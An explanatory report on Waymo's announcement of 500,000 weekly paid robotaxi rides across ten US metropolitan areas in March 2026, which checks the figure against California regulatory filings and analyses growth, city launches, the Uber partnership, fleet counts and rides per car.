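# Waymo's 500,000 Weekly Paid Robotaxi Rides in Ten US Cities

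## What did Waymo announce in March 2026?

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers within a defined area with no human driver. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and grew out of a Google research project that began in 2009. People hail its cars with a phone app, as they would an Uber.

On a Thursday in March 2026, Waymo posted on the social network X that it was providing 500,000 paid rides every week. Oh's article *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* puts this at about 50 rides a minute and compares the weekly total with the 50,000 that Waymo reported in May 2024.

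The rides took place in ten metropolitan areas, which TechCentral.ie (2026) listed at the start of March as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo had opened the last four only in February, and only to people it had invited through its app, so the count of ten slightly overstates how widely the service was available. When Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion funding round at the start of February, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week from the first six areas, and those six almost certainly still produced most of the half million in March.

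Sources differ on how many cities Waymo serves. In September 2026, after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave the total as 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gave it as 13 metropolitan areas.

The ride figure is usually reported alongside a fleet of "over 3,000" cars. *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* (Ashraf, 2026) reports that Waymo confirmed that number in February 2026. Most of the cars were Jaguar I-Paces, electric SUVs to which Waymo adds its own sensors and computers. But Oh dates the same fleet number to December 2025, so it was already about three months old when the ride figure came out. Herger notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes.

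### How a car drives without a driver

The standards body SAE International maintains a scale that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 the human may look away, but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving under set conditions, such as particular streets, speeds and weather, and if something fails it has to bring the car to a safe stop without help from anyone inside. Level 5 would remove the conditions, and nobody operates such a car. Highways News' *A big deal* placed Waymo at Level 4 in 2024 and Tesla's driver-assistance system at Level 2.

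The level describes who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives, so a Level 4 car could in principle drive terribly.

A customer opens the Waymo app, enters a destination inside the service area (the mapped zone where the cars can pick up and drop off riders), and accepts a price. The car stops nearby, and the customer unlocks it with the phone, gets in, and presses a button to start the trip. In March 2026, customers in Austin and Atlanta had to book through Uber's app under a partnership between Uber and Waymo. In a new city, Waymo usually begins by inviting people from a waiting list, and only they can book. Waymo (2026) reported that this stage ran from February to August in Dallas and let in nearly 150,000 riders before the company opened the service to anyone with the app.

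The cars carry three main kinds of sensor. Cameras pick up color and detail, such as traffic lights, signs, or a cyclist's raised arm. Lidar measures distances precisely, even in the dark, by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar works similarly with radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and copes better with rain and fog. Before opening an area, Waymo also maps the streets down to the lanes and curbs, and the car compares its sensor readings with the stored map to work out exactly where it is and what has changed. Many times a second, software predicts what nearby road users will do over the next few seconds and picks a path. If the software cannot resolve a scene, the car can query remote assistance staff, who answer questions or suggest a path but do not steer.

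Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether a robotaxi needs all this equipment. BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch* summarizes Waymo's position that a fully autonomous car needs several types of sensor to be safe at scale. The reasoning is that different sensors fail in different circumstances. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Tesla relies on cameras alone, arguing that humans drive with their eyes. Cameras are also much cheaper.

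### From a Google project to a public service

Google started the project in January 2009. It hired engineers, including Dmitri Dolgov, who had built Stanford University's entries for the driverless-vehicle contests held in 2005 and 2007 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Alphabet. For a long time, outsiders rode free in the early cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Reaches 50,000 Paid Customer Trips A Week* (2024) dates the start of commercial service to December 2018. The service began in the Phoenix area, at first with safety drivers aboard many of the cars. In October 2020 Waymo became the first company to offer the general public rides with no one at the wheel, also in the Phoenix area.

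The project took more than eleven years to offer a driverless ride that the public could book, and less than six more years to reach half a million rides a week.

Dolgov and Tekedra Mawakana have been Waymo's co-chief executives since April 2021. Dolgov oversees the technology and Mawakana runs the business side. In an interview carried in February by Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Mawakana set a goal of 1 million weekly trips by the end of the year, double the March figure.

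Waymo faced more competition in the United States when its closest rival, General Motors' Cruise, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise then took its whole fleet off the streets. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

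The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which suspended those permits, permits driverless cars to use the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits companies to carry paying passengers and publishes data on their trips. An operator needs permits from both. The DMV had approved a larger territory for Waymo and a new van, which Waymo calls the Ojai. Waymo then had to ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan to go with them, according to its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed with the CPUC on January 28.

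Two federal agencies also investigate robotaxi safety, though neither licenses robotaxi services. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update to the whole fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

### What the half million counts

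A paid ride is one completed trip for which Waymo charged a customer. A trip shared by four friends counts as one ride, and someone who commutes both ways by Waymo from Monday to Friday takes ten rides a week. The number of people carried each week could therefore be higher or lower than 500,000, depending on how many people share each car and how often the same customers ride.

The count leaves out free rides and test drives, and a six-block trip counts the same as a trip across Los Angeles. Waymo (2026) wrote on March 19 that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. Dividing that distance by 500,000 weekly rides gives roughly 8 miles of driving for each paid ride. The average paid ride must be shorter than that, because the total includes empty miles, which a car drives with no passenger while waiting, repositioning or heading to a pickup.

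The wording also differs between statements. The March post referred to "paid" rides. A month later, on Alphabet's quarterly earnings call, its chief executive reported that Waymo had "surpassed 500,000 fully autonomous rides per week", according to the transcript in Pichai (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call*. A free driverless promotional trip would count toward the second total but not the first. The gap is probably small, since Waymo charges for its ordinary service, but anyone charting these numbers together is mixing two slightly different quantities.

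A bigger problem is that all of these figures come from Waymo or its parent, which release them when they choose. Waymo announced the 50,000 figure in a post from its company account on May 9, 2024, which Digital Trends reproduced. The next milestone came that August in a post from Mawakana's personal account, as Neowin reported. Later figures appeared in a funding announcement, another post on X, and an earnings call. Without a fixed reporting date, Waymo can wait for a good week before publishing a number. Neither Oh nor Levin, in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, says what period the March number covers, so it could be a single busy week or an average over several.

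The figures are also rounded minimums. The investment research firm Sacra puts Waymo at 450,000 paid rides a week by December 2025, and two months later Waymo was still reporting "more than 400,000". Both can be true, so ridership may grow a lot or not at all while Waymo repeats the same milestone. Sacra's entry for November 4, 2026 still has Waymo at "more than 500,000" trips a week, by then with about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities. That isn't enough to conclude either that ridership had stood still since March or that it had grown in step with the fleet.

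There is one good outside check, because California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips to the CPUC. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, examined the data for the third quarter of 2026 and found 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day and 357,000 a week.

These numbers come from Waymo's own records, so the check is not fully independent. But Waymo reports them to a regulator that can revoke its permit, and they are unrounded totals for whole months. They also cover only California. If the national total in September had been exactly 500,000 rides a week, everywhere else combined, including Phoenix, would have needed to supply only about 143,000, which seems quite achievable. The data cannot confirm the March figure directly, because September was a record month in California and came half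 a year after the announcement. They do make it hard to believe that Waymo had inflated the figure by much.

### How other operators compare

No other American company was close to Waymo in March 2026. Levin reported that Tesla's Robotaxi service operated only in Austin, and that only a limited number of its cars ran without a human safety monitor. Amazon-owned Zoox was carrying passengers in a purpose-built pod in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and had just announced that it would expand both areas and start testing in Austin and Miami. Muller (2026), in *Axios San Diego*, described the two rivals as "still mostly in testing mode".

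Neither Levin nor Muller gives a weekly ride count for them, and a simple ranking would be difficult anyway because not all of their rides count as paid robotaxi rides. A Tesla trip may be paid, but if an employee is on board to intervene, it is not a robotaxi ride in the sense that applies to Waymo. Zoox's rides had no driver when it opened in Las Vegas in September 2025, but they were free, so its count of paid rides would have been zero.

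Tesla looks far larger than Waymo when measured by miles. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates that Tesla can collect data from roughly 50 times as many miles a month as Waymo drives. That is a real advantage for training software, but nearly all of those miles come from customers' own cars operating at Level 2, where a person behind the wheel has to stay alert. The mileage is therefore very weak evidence of how many people Tesla can carry without a driver.

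The only service of similar size is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu reported that Apollo Go had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. The Waymo figure closest in date is Sacra's 450,000 a week for that December, which would make Waymo much larger, though its lead over Tesla and Zoox was greater. "Fully driverless" excludes trips with a safety operator aboard, so the two figures are comparable in that respect, but Baidu's may include unpaid rides.

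## How did weekly rides grow tenfold in under two years?

The earliest of Waymo's weekly ride milestones, 10,000 rides a week, has the least certain date. CBT News' *Waymo hits 10M driverless rides, eyes expansion across U.S* dates it to August 2023. Human Progress, quoting a February 2025 TechCrunch report, puts it two years before that report, or around February 2023. CBT also describes the period from August 2023 to spring 2025 as less than a year, when it was about twenty months, so its dates may be unreliable. The tenfold growth starts from May 2024, and the dates from then on are more certain.

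On August 20, 2024, Mathews (2024) reported in *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* that Waymo had reached 100,000 paid rides a week. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, posted the 200,000 figure on X in February 2025, and CNBC's *Waymo reports 250,000 paid robotaxi rides per week in U.S* followed in April. Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) adds that the company passed 1 million rides a month that spring. For late 2025, eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates* cites a letter in which the investment firm Tiger Global put weekly rides above 450,000, in line with Sacra's figure. Pichai gave a lower figure on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held on February 4.

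| Date | Rides a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February or August 2023 | 10,000 | Human Progress; CBT News |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Oh |
| August 2024 | over 100,000 | Mathews |
| February 2025 | over 200,000 | Human Progress |
| April 2025 | over 250,000 | CNBC |
| Spring 2025 | about 230,000 (from "over 1 million" a month) | Waymo |
| Late 2025 | over 450,000 | eWeek |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | Alphabet |
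| March 2026 | 500,000 | Levin |

Weekly paid rides grew from 50,000 to 500,000 in 22 months. At a constant monthly growth rate r, (1 + r)²² = 10, so rides would have grown about 11% a month and doubled every 6.6 months.

Monthly growth slowed sharply over the period. Weekly rides doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 in a little over three months (about 23% a month). Doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 took six months (12% a month), and doubling from 250,000 to 500,000 took eleven months (6.5% a month). If the summer 2024 rate had continued, Waymo would have reached roughly 5 million rides a week by March 2026.

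In absolute terms, though, growth was speeding up. Over those same three periods, Waymo's weekly total rose by about 15,000, 16,000 and 23,000 rides a month. Growth was therefore faster than linear but slower than exponential. Percentage growth normally slows for a service that started small, and the slowdown doesn't by itself mean that demand was running out.

The annual totals fit the milestones reasonably well. Waymo counted 15 million rides in 2025, an average of 288,000 a week, which is about what one would expect if weekly rides began the year below 200,000 and ended it above 400,000. The company was less consistent about its growth rate. Waymo wrote that its annual volume had "more than tripled", while Mawakana said in the interview carried by Claims Journal that trips had quadrupled in 2025. Tripled is closer to the truth, judging by figures from the state where outsiders can check.

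### Checking against California

Waymo can choose when to announce a milestone, but the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires it to file a report for every quarter, due about a month after the quarter ends. Waymo redacts much of the detail as confidential, but the monthly totals are public, and Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, lists them. Dividing each total by the days in the month and multiplying by seven gives a weekly rate to compare with Waymo's announcements.

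| Month | California rides a week | Announced US rides a week | California's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 32,400 | 50,000 | 65% |
| August 2024 | 70,500 | 100,000 | 71% |
| February 2025 | 139,900 | 200,000 | 70% |
| April 2025 | 181,100 | 250,000 | 72% |
| February 2026 | 305,100 | 400,000 | 76% |
| March 2026 | 307,800 | 500,000 | 62% |
| April 2026 | 330,400 | 500,000 | 66% |

Waymo's rides in California grew 9.5-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, which is good evidence that the tenfold national growth was real. National growth could differ much from California's only if growth in the rest of the country had been very different.

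California's share is approximate for three reasons. Waymo announced the 50,000 figure on May 9, 2024, and California's daily trips that month were about 50% higher than in April, so the whole-month average probably overstates the state's share on that date. The 2026 totals are slight undercounts because they leave out some trips that Waymo redacted in a separate, much smaller filing for its pilot permits. Some trips were also free. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that 95.5% to 96.1% of California trips in 2025 carried a fare, depending on the quarter. If that held in April 2026, about 316,000 of the 330,400 weekly trips were paid, or 63% of the national figure instead of 66%.

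Full-year totals avoid having to match one week to one month. The filings add up to 10.5 million California trips in 2025, or 70% of Waymo's 15 million nationwide. California's 2024 total was 3.1 million, so rides there grew 3.4-fold in a year, and Mawakana's "quadrupled" looks rounded up generously.

The February and March 2026 rows are hard to reconcile. California added almost no rides in that time, so if Waymo had gone from about 400,000 rides a week to 500,000 in under two months, rides in the rest of the country would have had to nearly double, from roughly 100,000 to 190,000. That is hard to believe, because the four cities that opened in February were admitting only invited riders. More likely, "more than 400,000" was already well out of date when Pichai used it, and Tiger Global's figure of 450,000 in late 2025 was probably more accurate. Starting from that figure, rides outside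 California would have needed to grow by only about 15% to 25% by March, depending on the month of Tiger Global's letter.

The slowdown is also clearer in California's figures than in the milestones. Weekly rides there grew by about 21% a month from May to December 2024, 7% a month through 2025, and under 3% a month from December 2025 to March 2026. Growth picked up to 7% in April. Hubbard, whose newsletter had reported the slowdown at the time, also cites an analysis by Matthew Raifman, who argued that weaker demand did not fully explain it.

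Month-to-month comparisons can mislead because months differ in length. CBT News emphasized a 27% jump in California rides in March 2025, but March has three more days than February, and rides per day rose only 14%. In February 2026, the monthly total fell 8%, but rides per day rose 2%.

### What drove the growth

The usual explanation for the growth in 2024 is that Waymo opened its service to more riders. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim's journal article on the CPUC data, found that California trips grew by an average of 15% a month from August 2023 to December 2025. Monthly growth peaked at about 50% in mid-2024, which Abdelhalim links to Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles and the end of the waiting list in San Francisco. Waymo's chief product officer told Mathews in August 2024 that more than 150,000 people were waiting to ride in Los Angeles.

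The 50% jump in May came before Waymo dropped the San Francisco waiting list in late June. The jump more likely came from the start of paid rides in Los Angeles that spring and from Waymo admitting people from the San Francisco list faster. Daily trips then kept growing by roughly a quarter to a third each month through August, which fits the opening of San Francisco.

Growth in California slowed after Waymo opened Los Angeles to everyone in November 2024. Daily trips in the state rose by 24% in October, before the opening, then by 15% in November, 4% in December and 2% in January. Dropping a waiting list adds potential customers without adding cars, so a service that is already busy can't serve much of the extra demand.

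The later growth in rides closely tracks the number of cars. Particle.news' *Waymo Fleet Jumps in California as Tesla Extends Austin Robotaxi Service* reports a national fleet of 1,500 cars in May 2025 and more than 2,000 that August. According to CPUC filings, 1,429 of the August cars were in California. These numbers are rough and Particle.news is an aggregator, but California's share of the cars, about 70%, matches its share of the rides. Between spring 2025 and March 2026, the fleet roughly doubled to 3,000 cars, and weekly rides also roughly doubled.

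That doesn't show whether cars or customers limited growth, since Waymo would presumably buy more cars when it expected more customers. According to Robotaxi Tracker, requests in California rose by 40% in the last quarter of 2025, and Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, about the same share as in the rest of the year, so supply kept up with requests. But these figures would leave out any people who opened the app, saw a twenty-minute wait or a high price, and closed it without requesting a ride.

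Completed trips rose by 40% from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, though Waymo's filings listed 1,796 census tracts, the small districts used for population counts, in both quarters. Part of the increase was a recovery from a bad summer, but daily trips also rose by 20% from September to December. A larger service area can't explain much of this growth, unless Waymo was expanding within tracts it already partly served.

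A larger service area probably did contribute to growth earlier in 2025. Waymo expanded its Bay Area zone and opened in Austin in March, between its announcements of 200,000 and 250,000 weekly rides. California's weekly rides rose by about 41,000 from February to April. The announced totals are too rounded to divide the 50,000 increase exactly, but most of it must have come from California, with Austin adding fairly little at first.

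Unrest in Los Angeles caused the bad summer. Waymo suspended service there in June 2025, and California's daily trips fell 31% from May. The drop is one of the few clues to how the state's rides divide between Los Angeles and the Bay Area, because Waymo redacts the trip counts for individual tracts. If Bay Area ridership held steady and the suspension lasted only part of the month, Los Angeles was supplying at least a third of California's rides, but neither condition is certain.

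The effect of freeways and airports is harder to see in the ride counts. Pichai singled out both on Alphabet's February call, and Waymo obtained permits for the San Jose and San Francisco airports in 2025. It began freeway rides for the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in mid-November. California's daily trips grew by 16% in October, before the freeways opened, then grew by 8% in November and fell by 4% in December. Freeways caused no visible surge, though they may have prevented a larger seasonal drop.

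The average California ride grew from 2.8 miles in May 2024 to 3.6 miles in October 2025 and 3.9 miles in March 2026. Abdelhalim attributes the increase since mid-2025 to freeways and to expansion into less dense suburbs. Most of the 1.1-mile increase came before the public could ride on freeways, so the suburbs probably contributed more. Airport trips could have contributed too, but the published totals do not separate them. Because trips got longer, the distance Waymo's cars drove with riders aboard in California grew 13-fold from May 2024 to March 2026, faster than the number of rides.

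Another measure, passenger miles, counts each person's journey separately, so two people riding three miles together make six passenger miles. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows passenger miles rising from under half a million a month before mid-2024 to nearly five million in September 2025. The measure has become less reliable since then. The filings imply 1.26 passengers per trip in March 2026 and 1.56 in April. People don't start sharing taxis that much more within a month, so Waymo probably changed how it counts or estimates passengers.

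New cities explain at best the smaller part of the growth, although Oh credits it to "a rapid expansion to new markets", from Austin to Orlando. Between February 2025, when Waymo had paid service in three metropolitan areas, and March 2026, when it had ten, weekly rides rose by about 300,000. California gained no new metropolitan area in that time but supplied about 168,000 of the added rides, or 56%. The other 132,000 came from everywhere else, including any growth in Phoenix, which Waymo had served for years. Only Waymo knows how much Phoenix grew, so 132,000 is the most that the new cities could have added. These figures are estimates based on rounded milestones.

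## Which ten cities were served, and on what terms?

In March 2026, Waymo's service was open to everyone in only five of its ten metropolitan areas. The other five were still limited to invited riders. Miami had admitted its first invited riders in January (Waymo, 2026), and the other four areas had opened in February.

The table lists the areas by opening date. For the first five, that is when anyone could book a driverless ride, and for the other five, it is when the first invited riders got in. The sizes are April estimates from Electrek's *Waymo expands robotaxi coverage more than 20%* (2026), so they may be slightly off for March.

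| Metropolitan area | Opened | Who could book in March 2026 | App | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | Anyone | Waymo or Uber | 315 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | June 2024 | Anyone | Waymo | 260 |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | Anyone | Waymo | 120 |
| Austin | March 2025 | Anyone | Uber | 90–130 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | Anyone | Uber | 65 |
| Miami | January 2026 | Invited riders | Waymo | 60 |
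| Dallas | February 2026 | Invited riders | Waymo | 50 |
| Houston | February 2026 | Invited riders | Waymo | 25 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | Invited riders | Waymo | 60 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | Invited riders | Waymo | 60 |

Phoenix and the Bay Area made up about half of the roughly 1,100 square miles served, and the five areas open only to invited riders made up less than a quarter. Houston's zone covered about 4% of the land inside the city limits. Electrek's *Waymo adds 4 more cities to its robotaxi service, now 10 total* describes the four zones added in February as starting downtown and spreading outward, except in Orlando, where the zone mostly ran toward the resorts and included Disney World. None of these four zones included an airport or a highway.

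The number of cars varied even more than the area, which a count of ten cities doesn't show. KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026) reported that Houston would start with "dozens" of cars. That same week, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis now available in 10 cities* (2026) reported that the Bay Area had more than 1,000 cars, over a third of the national fleet.

### From mapping to an open service

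Waymo opens a city in stages. Employees first map the streets by driving them manually. Next, the software drives while an employee sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. The cars then run with nobody in the driver's seat, either empty or carrying only Waymo staff. After that, Waymo offers rides to invited members of the public, and finally to anyone with the app.

The biggest technical step is removing the employee from the car, because nobody inside can then correct a mistake. In the newer cities, public rides have followed quickly. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced the start of driverless operations in Miami in November 2025, and the first public riders followed about two months later. On July 8, 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that staff-only driverless rides would soon begin in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Three of those cities had public riders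 by September 1. Earlier launches took much longer. In Atlanta, Waymo began mapping and testing in 2018, started driverless tests in January 2025 and opened that June.

The invitation-only stage has more to do with the logistics of running a taxi service than with the cars' ability to drive. Axios reported in February that Waymo would hold back invitations until it had added cars and expanded its charging, servicing and maintenance. If Waymo opened to everyone on the first day with fifty cars, most people who tried the app would wait a very long time.

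Invitation-only service can still reach many people. Waymo had admitted over 150,000 riders from its lists in Miami and Orlando by the time service there opened to everyone in April, according to Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). In May, Waymo said tens of thousands of people were already using the service in Houston, according to Axios' *Waymo nearly doubles Houston service area before World Cup* (2026).

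| Area | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | January 2026 | April 15 | about 12 weeks |
| Orlando | February 24 | April 15 | 7 weeks |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 23 weeks |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 | 25 weeks |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | 33 weeks |
| Nashville | April 7 | June 25 | 11 weeks |
| San Diego and Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 6 weeks |

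San Antonio riders waited almost five times as long as Orlando's, though both cities started on the same day with zones of the same size. A shortage of cars can't fully explain this, because Orlando still had only a little over 50 in September. Waymo's February launch announcement, *Ready to Ride* (2026), promised only that all four cities would open to everyone "later this year", which they did.

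### Booking through Uber and Lyft

In Austin and Atlanta, the service was open to anyone, but customers couldn't be sure of getting a Waymo. When a customer orders an UberX or one of three similar options, Uber may match the request with a Waymo. Uber says that the customer has to accept the match, and that anyone who declines or doesn't respond gets a human driver. Uber handles depot work such as cleaning and repairs, while Waymo is responsible for the driving.

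Uber and Waymo's partnership had about 100 driverless cars in Austin less than four months after its March 2025 launch there, Fortune (2025) reported. By April 2026 the fleet had reached 300 and the service area had grown from 40 to 130 square miles, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026).

Waymo nonetheless wants its own customers in both cities. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg interview in which Mawakana called the Uber arrangement "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders who wanted a Waymo. She said Waymo partnered early on because it lacked scale, and that it was now important to have a direct relationship with riders. People who know Waymo's app from San Francisco expect it to work in Austin too.

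Waymo has given notice that it will launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, alongside the Uber service, according to an Uber spokesperson in Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The existing cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out, so "cuts ties" overstates what Waymo has arranged so far. Exclusivity ends in January for both companies, and Uber can then bring other companies' robotaxis into the two cities.

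Uber would have other cars to offer by then. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber plans to source up to 20,000 self-driving Lucids and has ordered 10,000 robotaxis from Rivian for delivery starting in 2028.

Phoenix had a looser arrangement. Waymo offered rides there through both its own app and Uber, so riders could still have booked without Uber. Smart Cities Dive, citing the Financial Times, reports that the three-year Uber partnership there ended in May 2026, so it was still running when Waymo announced 500,000 weekly paid rides.

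In Nashville, the first city Waymo added after March, it partnered with Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Riders can book the cars through either the Waymo or Lyft app, and a Lyft subsidiary looks after the fleet. Waymo gets help with the depot and some extra demand while keeping its own app. This arrangement is probably closer to what Waymo would now want in Austin.

### Where the cars are

The best public breakdown of the fleet is a Bloomberg table from September 2026, which Herger reproduces. Its listed source is Waymo, but most of the numbers are rounded minimums.

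| Metropolitan area | Cars in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 |
| Phoenix | over 500 |
| Austin | over 300 |
| Atlanta | over 200 |
| Miami | over 200 |
| Nashville | over 100 |
| Dallas | 100 |
| Orlando | over 50 |
| Houston | over 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each |

Herger puts the total at 3,800 or more. On that basis, the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix had about two-thirds of all the cars, and the five areas open to everyone in March had about four-fifths. The four areas that opened in February together had perhaps 6 or 7%, even after half a year of growth, which was fewer cars than Austin had.

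California's share of Waymo's fleet fell from about 70% in August 2025 to between 55 and 60% in September 2026.

The size of a city's zone is a poor guide to how much service the city gets. Phoenix had the largest zone in the September table, at 350 square miles, but only about 1.4 cars per square mile. Houston had about one car per square mile, the Bay Area had about 3.6, and Los Angeles had more than 7 if its zone was still close to the 120 square miles listed.

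Herger also estimates from the table that Waymo might be providing 4 million rides a month, which is almost certainly too high. He starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, but Waymo reported about that many to the CPUC for all of California in April. Scaling up the statewide figure by California's share of the cars would give roughly 2.5 million a month, and even that assumes that cars elsewhere are as busy as California's.

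### From ten areas to fifteen

Nashville became the eleventh area in April. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on September 1, when Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave the total as 14 cities. Herger's count of 13 looks like a mistake, since the table on the same page has 14 rows. Las Vegas became the fifteenth city when it opened to invited riders on September 14. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, counted it as the fourth launch of the month. The Bloomberg text on Slashdot still gave 14 in November, presumably repeating the earlier total. That month, only Denver and Las Vegas were still limited to invited riders.

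Most of the new territory was in cities Waymo already served. The total service area grew from about 1,100 square miles in April to about 1,900 in October, and the five new areas accounted for about 300 of the added 800. Miami's zone grew from 60 to about 150 square miles, Orlando's and Houston's roughly doubled, and Los Angeles's grew from 120 to over 210. The Dallas and San Antonio zones barely changed. By October about 11 million people lived inside a Waymo zone, up from 1.65 million in February 2024.

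Most of the growth in rides also came from places Waymo already served. Expanding the zone in an existing city makes the old zone more useful, because customers can reach more destinations from it. The expansion can also start without a new depot, while a new city needs a depot, staff and a local map before it earns anything.

Waymo had also announced 2026 launches in Detroit, Minneapolis, New Orleans and Washington, DC, but none had opened to the public by November. The law is the obstacle in some of these cities, and Waymo is still testing in others.

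Waymo's plans abroad are also running late, at least in London. Popa notes that Waymo had planned to start commercial service there in September 2026 but had not received a permit by the middle of that month. London still had no public service in November. Waymo has given dates of 2027 for Tokyo, Madrid and Munich, and 2028 for Singapore and Toronto. These are best read as targets, given the delay in London.

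### Why the early cities are mostly warm

None of the ten areas served in March has a regular snowy season, though Atlanta and Dallas get occasional ice storms. Nine are in the southern half of the country, from Phoenix to Orlando, and the tenth is the Bay Area, where snow almost never falls at street level.

Snow interferes with several parts of the system at once. It hides the lane markings and curbs that the car compares with its stored map, and plowed banks make the road narrower than the map shows. Falling flakes reflect lidar pulses and can show up as clutter in front of the car. Slush and ice cover the sensors. The car also needs more room to stop on a slippery surface, and the software has to work out how much more before it brakes.

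A robotaxi company in Atlanta can lose very little by shutting down for the two or three days a year when the roads freeze. In Minneapolis, the same policy would keep the cars parked for much of the winter while Waymo kept paying for them and the depot. Waymo's February announcement mentions "freezing temperatures" among the conditions its technology handles, but driving on a cold, dry road is much easier than driving on a snow-covered one.

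Laws and city layout may also explain the choice of cities. Texas, Florida, Arizona and Georgia all had early laws allowing driverless cars, while New York, Boston and Chicago have both snow and legal obstacles, so it is hard to tell how much climate mattered. Los Angeles and Phoenix would have been attractive even without their weather, because they are large, spread out and built around the car.

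Of the five areas added after March, only Denver gets much snow, around four to five feet in a typical year. Waymo opened there in early September, a few weeks before the first snow usually arrives, and had only dozens of cars in the city. It has also been testing in Fairbanks, Alaska, where winter temperatures often drop below −20°F.

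## How hard do the cars work, and does the service make money?

In March 2026 the average Waymo car gave roughly 20 paid rides a day, and the company was losing money. Both facts are hard to establish because Waymo publishes no accounts of its own and seldom gives an exact fleet size unless a regulator requires it.

### Counting the cars

When Waymo recalls its driving software, it must tell NHTSA how many vehicles are affected. Waymo owns all of them, so these counts should be exact. Three of its filings cover nearly the whole fleet: NHTSA *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* *25E084* (2025), *26E026* (2026) and *26E035* (2026).

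| Date of the count | Cars | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive without a human |
| April 20, 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars able to drive without a human |
| May 19, 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a human |
| October–November 2026 | about 4,000 | The whole fleet, according to press and analysts |

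A generation is one version of Waymo's sensors, computers and software. The Jaguar I-Pace carries the fifth, and the Ojai van carries the sixth.

Waymo decided on the freeway recall in June and filed the count of 3,871 cars in early July. That count excludes the Ojai, so the full fleet in May must have been larger, which makes the later figure of 4,000 look low. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gave that figure in October, and Sacra's *Waymo* repeated it in November. By then, all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix could get an Ojai, and San Diego had opened with only Ojais. The 4,000 may be heavily rounded, or it may cover only cars that carry customers, whereas a recall covers every car with the software, including spares, cars under repair and test cars in cities that have not opened.

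### Rides per car

Each Waymo car gave an estimated 137 rides a week in March, or just under 20 a day. This assumes the fleet grew steadily between November 2025 and April, which would put it at around 3,650 cars in March. Dividing the 500,000 weekly rides by November's 3,067 cars gives 163 rides per car per week, or about 23 a day, which is too high because the ride figure is four months newer than that fleet count. Using the April count gives 132 a week, or 19 a day, which is probably slightly too low.

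Cars in California seem to be busier than that. In September 2026 they gave about 357,000 rides a week, and the fleet table that Herger reproduces lists at least 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. That is up to 170 rides per car per week, or 24 a day. If Waymo's national total was still 500,000, the 1,700 or so cars elsewhere averaged about 12 a day. This is likely an underestimate because the national total had probably risen by then, but a car in a newly opened city with a small zone and few customers is bound to be idle more often.

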